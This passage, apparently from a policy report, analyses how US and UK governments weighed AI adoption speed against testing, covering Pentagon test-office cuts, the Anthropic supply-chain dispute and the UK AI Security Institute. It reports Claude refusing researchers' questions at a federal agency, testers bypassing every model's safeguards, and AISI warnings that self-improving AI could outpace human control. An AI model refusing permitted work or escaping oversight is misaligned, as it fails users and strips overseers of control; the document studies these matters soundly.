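Hegseth justifies the urgency by arguing that bureaucracy is dangerous. In a speech described in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats obstacles in testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

The argument for speed has merit, because troops who wait a year for a tool that spots incoming drones face a year of attacks without it, and test reports will not count the resulting casualties. In 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq asked for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, but the Pentagon did not make buying them a top priority until 2007.

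Poor testing also endangers troops. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren and other members of the armed services committees cited the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam, one of the scandals that led Congress to create an independent weapons test office in 1983 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

The Iraq example supports Hegseth's argument because commanders knew both the danger and the remedy. With a new AI model, nobody knows at first how many lives it would save or how often it would fail, and Hegseth offers no cases or figures in the strategy. His argument is a good reason to test urgent tools first and give them the most staff, but a weaker reason to treat testing as an obstacle.

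### What the department can waive

Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the things to eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under Michael and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. If a statute is in the way, the board can only refer the problem upwards.

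This document directly links race framing to weaker checks and proves both the intent and the authority to weaken them. Proving that a check was actually lost would also require a case in which the board waived a test that would otherwise have happened.

The limits that the board cannot remove are fairly narrow. By law, the test office oversees operational testing for major acquisition programmes, which are those above certain costs and any others that the defence secretary or the office's director designates, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* by the watchdog group POGO. A new fighter aircraft qualifies, but an updated version of a commercial language model rarely would on its own. Most of the checks on such an update are therefore department policy, which the board can waive.

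The department's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is also a policy rather than a statute, so the department can loosen it without a vote in Congress. The directive permits such weapons, but the 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Hegseth does not mention the directive in the strategy, but he orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his instructions.

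Hegseth also changed what the department means by "responsible AI". In 2020 the department adopted ethical principles under which its AI should be reliable, traceable and open to human control. The strategy's section on the subject, subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", covers none of these. It rejects models with "ideological" tuning and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The strategy contains no instructions for the staff who had worked on responsible AI, though it orders faster hiring of AI specialists.

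### Testing a model in thirty days

Testers of a hypothetical tool that marks vehicles in drone video as military or civilian would first measure its accuracy on stored footage in which they already know what each vehicle is. They would then try to fool it with camouflage or false data, while security staff decided whether it could run on military networks. Then soldiers would use it in conditions close to combat, with smoke, broken radio links and too little sleep. POGO says this operational testing is meant to find out whether a weapon is useful in combat, beyond meeting its technical specifications. The result depends partly on the soldiers, who may trust the tool too much or ignore it.

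Computers can do most of the work on stored footage overnight, but operational testing needs troops, vehicles and a training range, so a fixed deadline harms it most.

Suppose the testers can run 50 realistic trials a day and want to be 95% confident that the tool's failure rate is below some limit *p*. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Getting this chance down to 5% takes roughly 3 ÷ *p* trials.

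| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at 50 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 60 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 600 days |

If security approval and installation take ten of the 30 days, the testers have time for 1,000 trials. Even a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 330. That may be good enough for a tool that suggests where to look, but not for one that selects targets. The next version of the model may behave differently, which would make some of the trials out of date.

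The department could save time and still test every new version by running a standing set of automated tests on each one and reserving field trials for uses in which a mistake could kill. Testers could also start before public release if the developer allowed it, as the June 2026 order on advanced AI invites developers of the most capable models to do. Hegseth prefers to give operators the tools and collect feedback within days, which works well for office software, where a mistake does little harm and the user will probably notice it.

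In December 2025, GAO found that most of the department's own testing rules did not reflect good practice such as involving testers early, which would make programmes faster as well as safer. By August 2026, according to the lawmakers' letter, the department had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations.

### The cut to the weapons test office

The people best placed to help with this work were in the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which reports to both the defence secretary and Congress on whether weapons work. Hegseth had ordered drastic cuts to the office on 27 May 2025, more than seven months before the AI strategy. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he justified the cuts by citing an internal review that found redundant functions, outside the office's legal duties, that affected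 the ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems". He put its senior leaders on leave, ended its contractor support within a week and promised savings of more than $300 million a year.

Most of the figures below come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the reorganisation. The lawmakers' letter is the source for the budget cut and the removal of the reports.

| Measure | Before the order | Afterwards |
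|---|---|---|
| Money | Full budget | Cut by almost 80% |
| Staff (authorised civilian posts) | 89 | 30 in June 2025; 45 in January 2026 |
| Remit (weapon programmes overseen) | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Legal power | Oversight of major programmes | Unchanged |
| Freedom to publish | Unclassified annual reports online | All removed from its website by 31 July 2026 |

Sources disagree about the size of the office before the cut. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 people, including 82 civilians, which fits GAO's count of 89 civilian posts if a few were vacant. The lawmakers give 126 civilian posts. The office at first lost two-thirds of its civilian posts by GAO's count, or about three-quarters by the lawmakers' count.

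The rise to 45 posts brought the office back to about half the original number reported by GAO. Workload per post recovered further, partly because the office now oversees fewer weapons programmes. Each post covered about three programmes before the cut, nearly six just after it and fewer than four once there were 45 posts, assuming the list stayed at 173. With the old list of 265, each would still have covered almost six. These averages include all the office's civilian posts, even administrative ones, so the people who assess weapons had heavier workloads than the averages show.

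Those assessors told GAO that they had been given extra programmes, sometimes in unfamiliar kinds of warfare, and that troops were now at greater risk of receiving weapons with undocumented faults. The office also lost access to test data for about two months after its support contract stopped. GAO did find that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

Congress has tried to reverse part of the damage by requiring Hegseth, in the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. The lawmakers wrote in August that he was not meeting this requirement and had provided no analysis to justify the cut. They also objected to the missing annual reports, since the law requires an unclassified version.

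Urgency about AI does not explain the cut well. Hegseth's order does not mention AI, and a strategy issued in January 2026 cannot have caused a decision made in May 2025. The department has acknowledged that DOGE was involved in the internal review, which suggests the cut was part of a general campaign to save money. But Hegseth gave rapid deployment as a reason, and the cut was far too deep to be the office's share of ordinary savings. A wish to field weapons faster probably contributed, whether or not those weapons used AI.

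The test office's order and the AI strategy both assume that the department can do without any check that Congress has not written into law. This matters most for the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and quick purchases. In February 2026 the test office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such projects, and its staff feared that the armed services might use the route to avoid testing. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of them. Such a rule would usually go in the annual defence policy bill, but the bill for fiscal 2027 had stalled in the Senate by November, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

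### Anthropic's two conditions

Suppliers can also impose limits through their terms of sale. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

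Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. The department objected to a supplier having a veto. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the two sides agreed on what the military should do for now but disagreed about who could change it. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use, so its terms were only a contractual promise.

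On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

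The designations led to two lawsuits, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the department had shown no urgency that would justify acting before Anthropic could respond. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions it was meant to justify.

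The federal appeals court in Washington was more willing to accept the argument from urgency. In April it refused to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court as contrasting one company's financial losses with judicial interference in the supply of AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law concerned what the company does, whatever its motives.

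Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and partly on the department's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. That fear restates the department's argument about delay and lives. The evidence behind it is thin. Judge Lin's ruling describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

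Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court also rejected Anthropic's challenge to Hegseth's finding that only an immediate designation would suffice. Two courts, applying different laws, therefore reached different conclusions about whether the department could legally act so fast.

A wish to control how the military uses AI explains the department's conduct better than a wish for speed. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" directly to Anthropic, and replacing it meant moving all classified AI work to other models, which officials hoped to finish by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A department that cared only about fast adoption would have kept a tool it liked and used other suppliers for the two forbidden tasks. The retaliation that Judge Lin found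 may explain why the penalty went so far beyond ending a contract.

The loss of Anthropic's terms makes the public checks more important, because once suppliers accept "any lawful use", only statutes and the department's own policies limit how it uses their AI. The loss is not displacement, since the terms were not a safety institution.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, complaining that its terms ruled out battlefield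 management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). Those restrictions are much broader than the two conditions over which, by Judge Lin's account, the talks had broken down.

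## The United Kingdom: a growing safety institute and a safety law that never came

In 2025 and 2026, British ministers spoke of an AI race and a closing window of opportunity much as American officials did, but AISI's funding grew while the US testing centre's regular budget stayed flat. Three consecutive prime ministers, one Conservative and two Labour, gave AISI new money but no legal power over the companies whose models it tests, although Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for those companies.

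### An institute born of alarm

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They discussed the economy, but Sunak also asked why they had signed a statement that put the threat from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The three executives agreed to let a government team test their newest models before release. According to ПульсХаб's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025), a Russian repost of an English press report, Sunak turned the team into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) six months later. AISI had £100 million of public money, about ten times the budget of the American institute founded at the same time.

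In AISI's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government argued that developers' own safety research had no common standard, and that only a state could test for dangers to national security because such tests require secret knowledge. This is danger framing, but the government also argued for measuring before regulating, saying it could write effective rules only once it understood the technology better. A later government could use the same reasoning to postpone rules for as long as the technology kept changing.

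The clearest academic evidence that framing changed British AI policy comes from this period. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, analysed the role of ideas in policy and found that Britain shifted its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity. She describes the ability to set the agenda this way as a distinct kind of power. If framing can move a government towards safeguards, it could plausibly also move one away from them, though Cheung studied only the first case. The effect of the framing is also hard to separate from that of ChatGPT's release, which would have forced ministers to pay attention to AI whatever words they used.

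Chatham House, a London research institute, lists framing as only one of several conditions for a crisis to produce effective governance. The others include a legitimate authority able to act, existing channels for coordination, and aligned incentives. Britain had such an authority in Sunak. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, from the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, calls him "the driving force" behind the 2023 safety summit. The letter concerned his later role at Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. Other leaders heard the same warnings in 2023 and did less, so Sunak's personal interest probably explains a good part of what Britain did.

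The reaction began while he was still in office. In early 2024 a House of Lords committee complained that "apocalyptic concerns" were distorting policy, and its chair said Britain had to avoid missing an AI "goldrush", as ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* reported. The committee wanted a proportionate response to risks, and much of its worry was about a few large firms taking over the market. So window framing had reached Westminster before Labour won the election that July.

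### From danger to opportunity

In January 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of 50 measures to build data centres, support British AI companies and spread AI through public services. Its author, the technology investor Matt Clifford, had also advised the Conservatives, so the change of government explains less of the adoption drive than the dates suggest.

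Clifford himself used catch-up framing. He said that the country's economic engines faced a "long, slow death" if it adopted AI more slowly than its competitors, according to *Britain 'complacent' on AI take-up* (Prescott and Saunders, 2025). A year after the plan, ministers promised in *AI Opportunities Action Plan* to go "further and faster".

Liz Kendall, who became technology secretary in September 2025, described AI as a race with a deadline. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* on 28 January, Kendall (2026) said, "We are in a race for the future." The business magazine Raconteur reports that she also warned that month that Britain had two years to secure a place in AI before it missed its chance. She gave her reasons in an essay, *24 Months*, writing that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown four- or fivefold a year for over a decade, while the cost of using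 AI was falling tenfold each year. She wrote that this combination "does not reward the countries that wait".

These figures show that AI was changing quickly, but not why the window should close after two years instead of one or ten. For a government that only wants to use AI, falling costs may even be a reason to wait. At Kendall's rate, a ministry that would pay £1 million to run a tool today would pay £100,000 for the same work next year and £10,000 the year after. If it waited, it would lose the benefits of using the tool sooner, and its staff would have less practice. The case for hurrying is stronger for a country that wants its own chip designers and AI companies, since investors and engineers may settle elsewhere. Kendall was concerned with both using AI and building an industry, but the two-year warning suits the second aim much better.

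Some people ministers relied on for advice disliked this language. The computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall told MPs that "we do not want to see it as a race", though the press liked to portray it as one, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

Kendall treated AI as a source of risk as well as an opportunity. In April 2026, her department warned that Britain risked "losing out on race for the future" in *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, a press release about one of her speeches. The same month, Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that new models were becoming able to find software weaknesses that once only rare experts could find. At the AI Adoption Summit in June, Kendall (2026) said that winning on AI included "dealing with the risks".

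The plan also called for regulators to build up their AI expertise and to promote AI within their fields. More expertise would make regulators better at checking AI, but a duty to promote it creates the same conflict that American chief AI officers face. By January 2026 the government counted three-quarters of the plan's 50 measures as complete, though MLex's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan three-quarters complete, tech minister says* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether these included the measures for regulators.

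### Safety becomes security

On 14 February 2025, days after Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, then technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed AISI from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said of its scientists, "They are not looking into freedom of speech," and added that they did not decide what counted as bias or discrimination. They would study whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it might undermine human control.

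The change narrowed AISI's remit, which had originally covered harms to society, including biased outputs, as well as weapons and loss of control. People wrongly refused a loan or a benefit by a biased tool now have to turn to other bodies, such as the equality and data protection regulators. But Kyle kept the most speculative of the large risks in the remit. In his *Letter AI Security Institute* to Parliament, he wrote that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Four months later, the US Commerce Department told its own testing centre to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, which left much less room for speculative ones.

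Kyle expressed both kinds of urgency on this occasion. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and called AI a "once-in-a-generation opportunity", then said that none of its benefits would be possible without reducing its risks, because businesses would use only technology they could trust. That is a good argument for paying testers, but it gives a minister little reason to protect test results that would make businesses trust AI less.

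AI Now criticised the change for a different reason. It took AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' cyber weaknesses could be dangerous. Its concern was what AISI might help the state adopt. But the partnership could also improve the testing of military AI, which needs people who understand the models.

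Several explanations fit the new name. Ministers may have wanted to please Washington, where officials associated "safety" with censorship, and the timing after Paris is consistent with this. They may have thought AISI would do better work with fewer subjects. Or they may have wanted to keep it out of arguments over free speech, which would also have protected its funding. Urgency about adoption explains the accompanying speech better than the new remit, since dropping bias as a subject for AISI did not get any tool into use sooner.

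### How much AISI has, and what it can see

In June 2025, four months after the change of name, the Treasury's spending plans for the coming years gave the technology department £2 billion to carry out the Action Plan, including £240 million for AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The testing institute's money therefore came from the adoption drive's budget and made up 12% of it.

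Press accounts differ on how much larger AISI's budget is than the American centre's. Associated Press (2026) puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. That implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI, or £60 million at the 2026 exchange rate, which matches £240 million spread over four years. Including the American centre's loan raises its budget to about $15 million and lowers the ratio to between five and six. Early reports gave a ratio of ten because they compared AISI's founding grant with the American budget. Eight is the best single figure for the ratio before autumn 2026.

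That figure will soon be too low. In the October 2026 Budget, the chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million for AISI. If the government spends this over three years, AISI will have about £100 million a year, roughly 13 times the American centre's regular budget.

That Budget also shows how far the government's priorities had moved. *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology industry's trade body, techUK, breaks down an AI package of more than £700 million. At least £415 million went to security, compared with £140 million for British AI companies and their products and about £120 million for spreading AI around the country. techUK had asked for more money for AISI, so at least part of the industry regards public testing as useful, though it might respond differently to a law that allowed AISI to stop a release.

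Healey's department gave both danger and growth as reasons. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says investment in security would give investors confidence and "help drive adoption". The danger had become more obvious two days before the Treasury announced the package. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies shut down websites that day because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. In Britain, 32 government services went offline for a time, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* notes that the Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control.

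| Measure | AISI in its first year or so | AISI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £100m founding grant | £240m from the 2025 Spending Review, plus £120m from the 2026 Budget |
| Staff | Recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | More than three times as many as the US centre |
| Remit | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and social harms | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not bias or free speech |
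| Legal power | None | None |
| Freedom to publish | Results seldom published | Regular public reports; a public letter to the prime minister |

AISI's access to models has been less steady than its funding. By early 2025 it had tested 16 models, some before their release. But in September 2026 Anthropic withheld its newest model, according to the Financial Times. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* recounts that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised this with the prime minister in the Commons. The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* reports concern that Britain's light-touch approach might not be enough.

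The gap did not last long. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The mention of the US government suggests that it had some say in the matter, which would be unsurprising after its June restriction on foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. More money could not have solved this problem for AISI. A British law might have helped, but only if the company valued the British market enough to comply and its own government allowed it to.

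AISI publishes more than it used to. According to ПульсХаб, in its early years the institute rarely released its findings or made clear whether companies had acted on them. In December 2025 it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of tests. The technology department's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they examined, but that the time needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The report contains no policy recommendations. That probably makes it easier for a government to publish, and it also leaves ministers free to draw no conclusions from it.

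### The law that did not arrive

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In December 2025, with no bill in Parliament, more than 100 parliamentarians asked for one in a campaign by ControlAI, a group that wants to prohibit superintelligence. The technology department replied that AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep pace, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. That framework relies on existing regulators, each responsible for its own industry. A medical regulator can check an AI tool that reads scans, but no British regulator has the job of checking a general-purpose model before its release.

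The Guardian reported on 18 September that officials' work on compulsory pre-release testing had lapsed in mid-2026. The report came soon after Anthropic withheld its model, so the case for compulsory testing became easiest to make when officials had stopped preparing for it.

The manifesto and the work on compulsory tests are reasonable evidence that a law was on its way. It is much harder to show that the adoption drive stopped it, because at least four other factors could explain the delay.

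The simplest explanation for the law's absence is that the government put other business first. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), written by a supporter of the law, blames "competing priorities". Governments do drop promises for lack of parliamentary time, but Labour has had more than two years, and the law would cover few enough companies for the bill to be short.

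Ministers may have concluded that existing rules were enough, as the department said. But that same month the government's own testers at AISI reported that the length of some cyber tasks AI could do unaided was doubling about every eight months.

Pressure from abroad and from industry is a more persuasive explanation. ControlAI urged Starmer to resist the White House, which has opposed strict rules. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, told City AM that AI companies were lobbying governments to stall regulation by claiming that it would crush innovation. Miotti is a campaigner, so his word alone proves little about what ministers heard. But the claim he describes is the usual argument for hurrying, and if it swayed ministers, lobbying and urgency framing worked together.

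The change of prime minister in July 2026 is another possible explanation, at least for the testing work. The abolition of the technology department could easily have interrupted a half-finished policy without anyone deciding against it, but this cannot explain the two years before July 2026.

Comparing the law with AISI gives limited evidence that the adoption drive displaced only safety work that got in its way. Both were meant to make frontier models safer, and both had the same ministers. The voluntary institute, which cannot hold up a release, grew more than anyone could have expected in 2023, while the law, which could have delayed companies that Britain was trying to attract, stalled. But the law also faced obstacles unrelated to the adoption drive. It needed months of parliamentary time, whereas a chancellor can fund an institute through a budget, and it would have provoked both Washington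 and the companies even if no minister had mentioned a race. Nobody has produced a document showing that a minister dropped the bill for the sake of adoption, so the evidence remains suggestive.

UnHerd (2026) reports that the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September 2026 to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. The bill, drafted by ControlAI, goes far beyond the party's manifesto, which promised to regulate powerful models, not ban them. A government could support compulsory testing and still oppose the bill.

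### Old computers and empty posts

The bodies that check government's own use of technology found more ordinary problems than superintelligence, including skills shortages and outdated computer systems. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed 87 public bodies in late 2023, and 70% said a lack of skills was a barrier to using AI. In March 2025, two months after the Action Plan, the Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that about 28% of central government's computer systems were "legacy", meaning too old to maintain properly, and that 21 of the 72 highest-risk legacy systems had no money for repairs. About half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 remained unfilled.

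These findings matter for safety because AI tools depend on the underlying systems. Suppose a department connects a new AI assistant to a 30-year-old benefits database. The assistant may work well on clean test data but give wrong answers from records with missing dates, and an attacker who gets into the database can change what the assistant reads. Testing the model on its own would not reveal either problem.

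The committee also criticised progress on the public register of algorithms, in which departments are supposed to describe the automated tools that affect people. By January 2025 the register held only 33 records. If a tool is missing, people may never learn that it influenced a decision, and auditors and journalists cannot easily find out how many tools there are to check. A long register can also be poor if it is padded, as the American list was.

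None of this is good evidence of displacement, because the old systems, the vacancies and the thin register all predate the Action Plan. A hurried adoption drive can, however, make these weaknesses more dangerous by introducing new tools while they remain. The auditors and MPs kept their freedom to publish, as the GAO has in the United States, and used it while ministers were calling for speed.

Ministers later conceded much of the criticism. In January 2026 the government admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed over many years, and that it could not meet its target of protecting all public bodies against known weaknesses by 2030 (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

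### July 2026: a department disappears

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026. As he formed his first cabinet, he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created only three years earlier. AISI moved to a new central department, the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Narayan, previously a junior minister, was to attend cabinet as AI minister. Four days later Lord Vallance, a former science minister, became chair of an AI Taskforce that reports to Burnham and took over responsibility for AISI, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026).

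Ministers said they wanted technology policy to be part of every department's work. The official statement, quoted in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), described technology and innovation as the foundation of "all future industry, culture, and public service delivery". Their position had some merit. Ball also quotes Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, who thought the old department had suffered from low morale and too much deference to American technology companies.

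AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, objected that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, Raconteur reports. That is a serious risk for an institute that relies mainly on a small group of researchers with better-paid offers elsewhere. Clifford called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste time. One consultant who works with the government told Ball that he expected to get nothing done before September or October. The Institute for Government puts the initial cost of a new department at £15 million or more, a quarter of AISI's annual spending.

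Critics did most of the urgency framing in this argument. Some in the industry estimated that the upheaval would use up six of Kendall's 24 months. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) used similar language to argue for government action in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, and warned that Burnham would have to balance his domestic aims against a harsher international situation. Business leaders disagreed. The Institute of Directors "warmly" welcomed the promotion of AI to cabinet level in its *IoD Letter to Artificial Intelligence Minister The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* (2026).

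Koopman (2026) reports in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that nearly two months after the shake-up, ministers admitted they had not yet allocated a "small number of policy areas" and that some staff still did not know where they would work. The business department received AI growth, investment and infrastructure, and the culture department received cyber security and digital government. The prime minister's office received both AISI and the job of spreading AI through the civil service.

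The prime minister's office now both pushes officials to use AI faster and oversees AISI, which tests AI for dangerous abilities. These jobs will often have little to do with each other, because AISI studies frontier models rather than tax office chatbots. But they would conflict if AISI found a serious fault in a model the office had just bought for half a million civil servants. On the other hand, AISI's warnings can now reach the prime minister much more directly, which turned out to matter within months.

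Parliament also had trouble reaching AISI. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained on 7 September that AISI had left a July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The reorganisation may have caused the delay, but it is hard to be sure because the request came so early in July or so near the change of government. AISI has no statutory duties for Parliament to enforce, so committees depend on its cooperation, much as AISI depends on the companies' cooperation.

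The change of prime minister is by far the best explanation for the reorganisation. Burnham wanted to restructure the government, and breaking up the department responsible for the adoption drive was part of that. He also moved AISI next to the prime minister, and its budget was increased three months later. Both would be strange choices if the aim had been to speed up adoption at the expense of safety.

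### 30 November 2026

In September 2026, Burnham told the United Nations that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. On 30 November he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the panel of MPs that questions the prime minister, and spoke about a letter from AISI's directors. The directors published the letter the same day at his request (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

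The directors were concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. AI companies already use their models to help make the next ones, and the directors thought that full recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

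AISI's evidence on speed came from its own tests. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could do unaided was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still, as ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports. If a model can do a one-hour task today, doubling every eight months would bring it to nearly three hours in a year, while doubling every five months would bring it to more than five. But cyber tasks are only one kind of work, and doing them unaided is a long way from designing a better AI system.

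The letter is a good sign for AISI's freedom to publish, since it contained a bleak judgement about the technology that the government was promoting. But Burnham wanted the warning made public to support a policy he was announcing that day, so publishing a finding that embarrassed him would be a harder test of that freedom.

Four days before the hearing, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most benefits for people of working age, had taken its online services down because of a cyberattack. Payments continued, and the department had found no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. Burnham first told MPs that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI, then said that the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street's written statement made only the first, weaker claim. Martin notes that the government had not named a suspect or explained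 whether AI had helped human hackers or acted by itself.

Shortly before the attack, Britain's cyber security centre had said that AI-assisted attacks were rising sharply but exploited familiar weaknesses. If this attack did too, the remedy would have been to repair old systems, as the Public Accounts Committee had asked in 2025. The attack made Burnham's warning more vivid, but it wasn't much evidence for recursive self-improvement.

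He announced a cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 leaders to agree in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
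- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first three could become rules that an inspector might enforce, while the fourth is closer to a wish. For now, Burnham has only "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluating their models. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and assigned it to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. All of this adds to AISI's work, so the £120 million increase will provide less money per task than it appears to.

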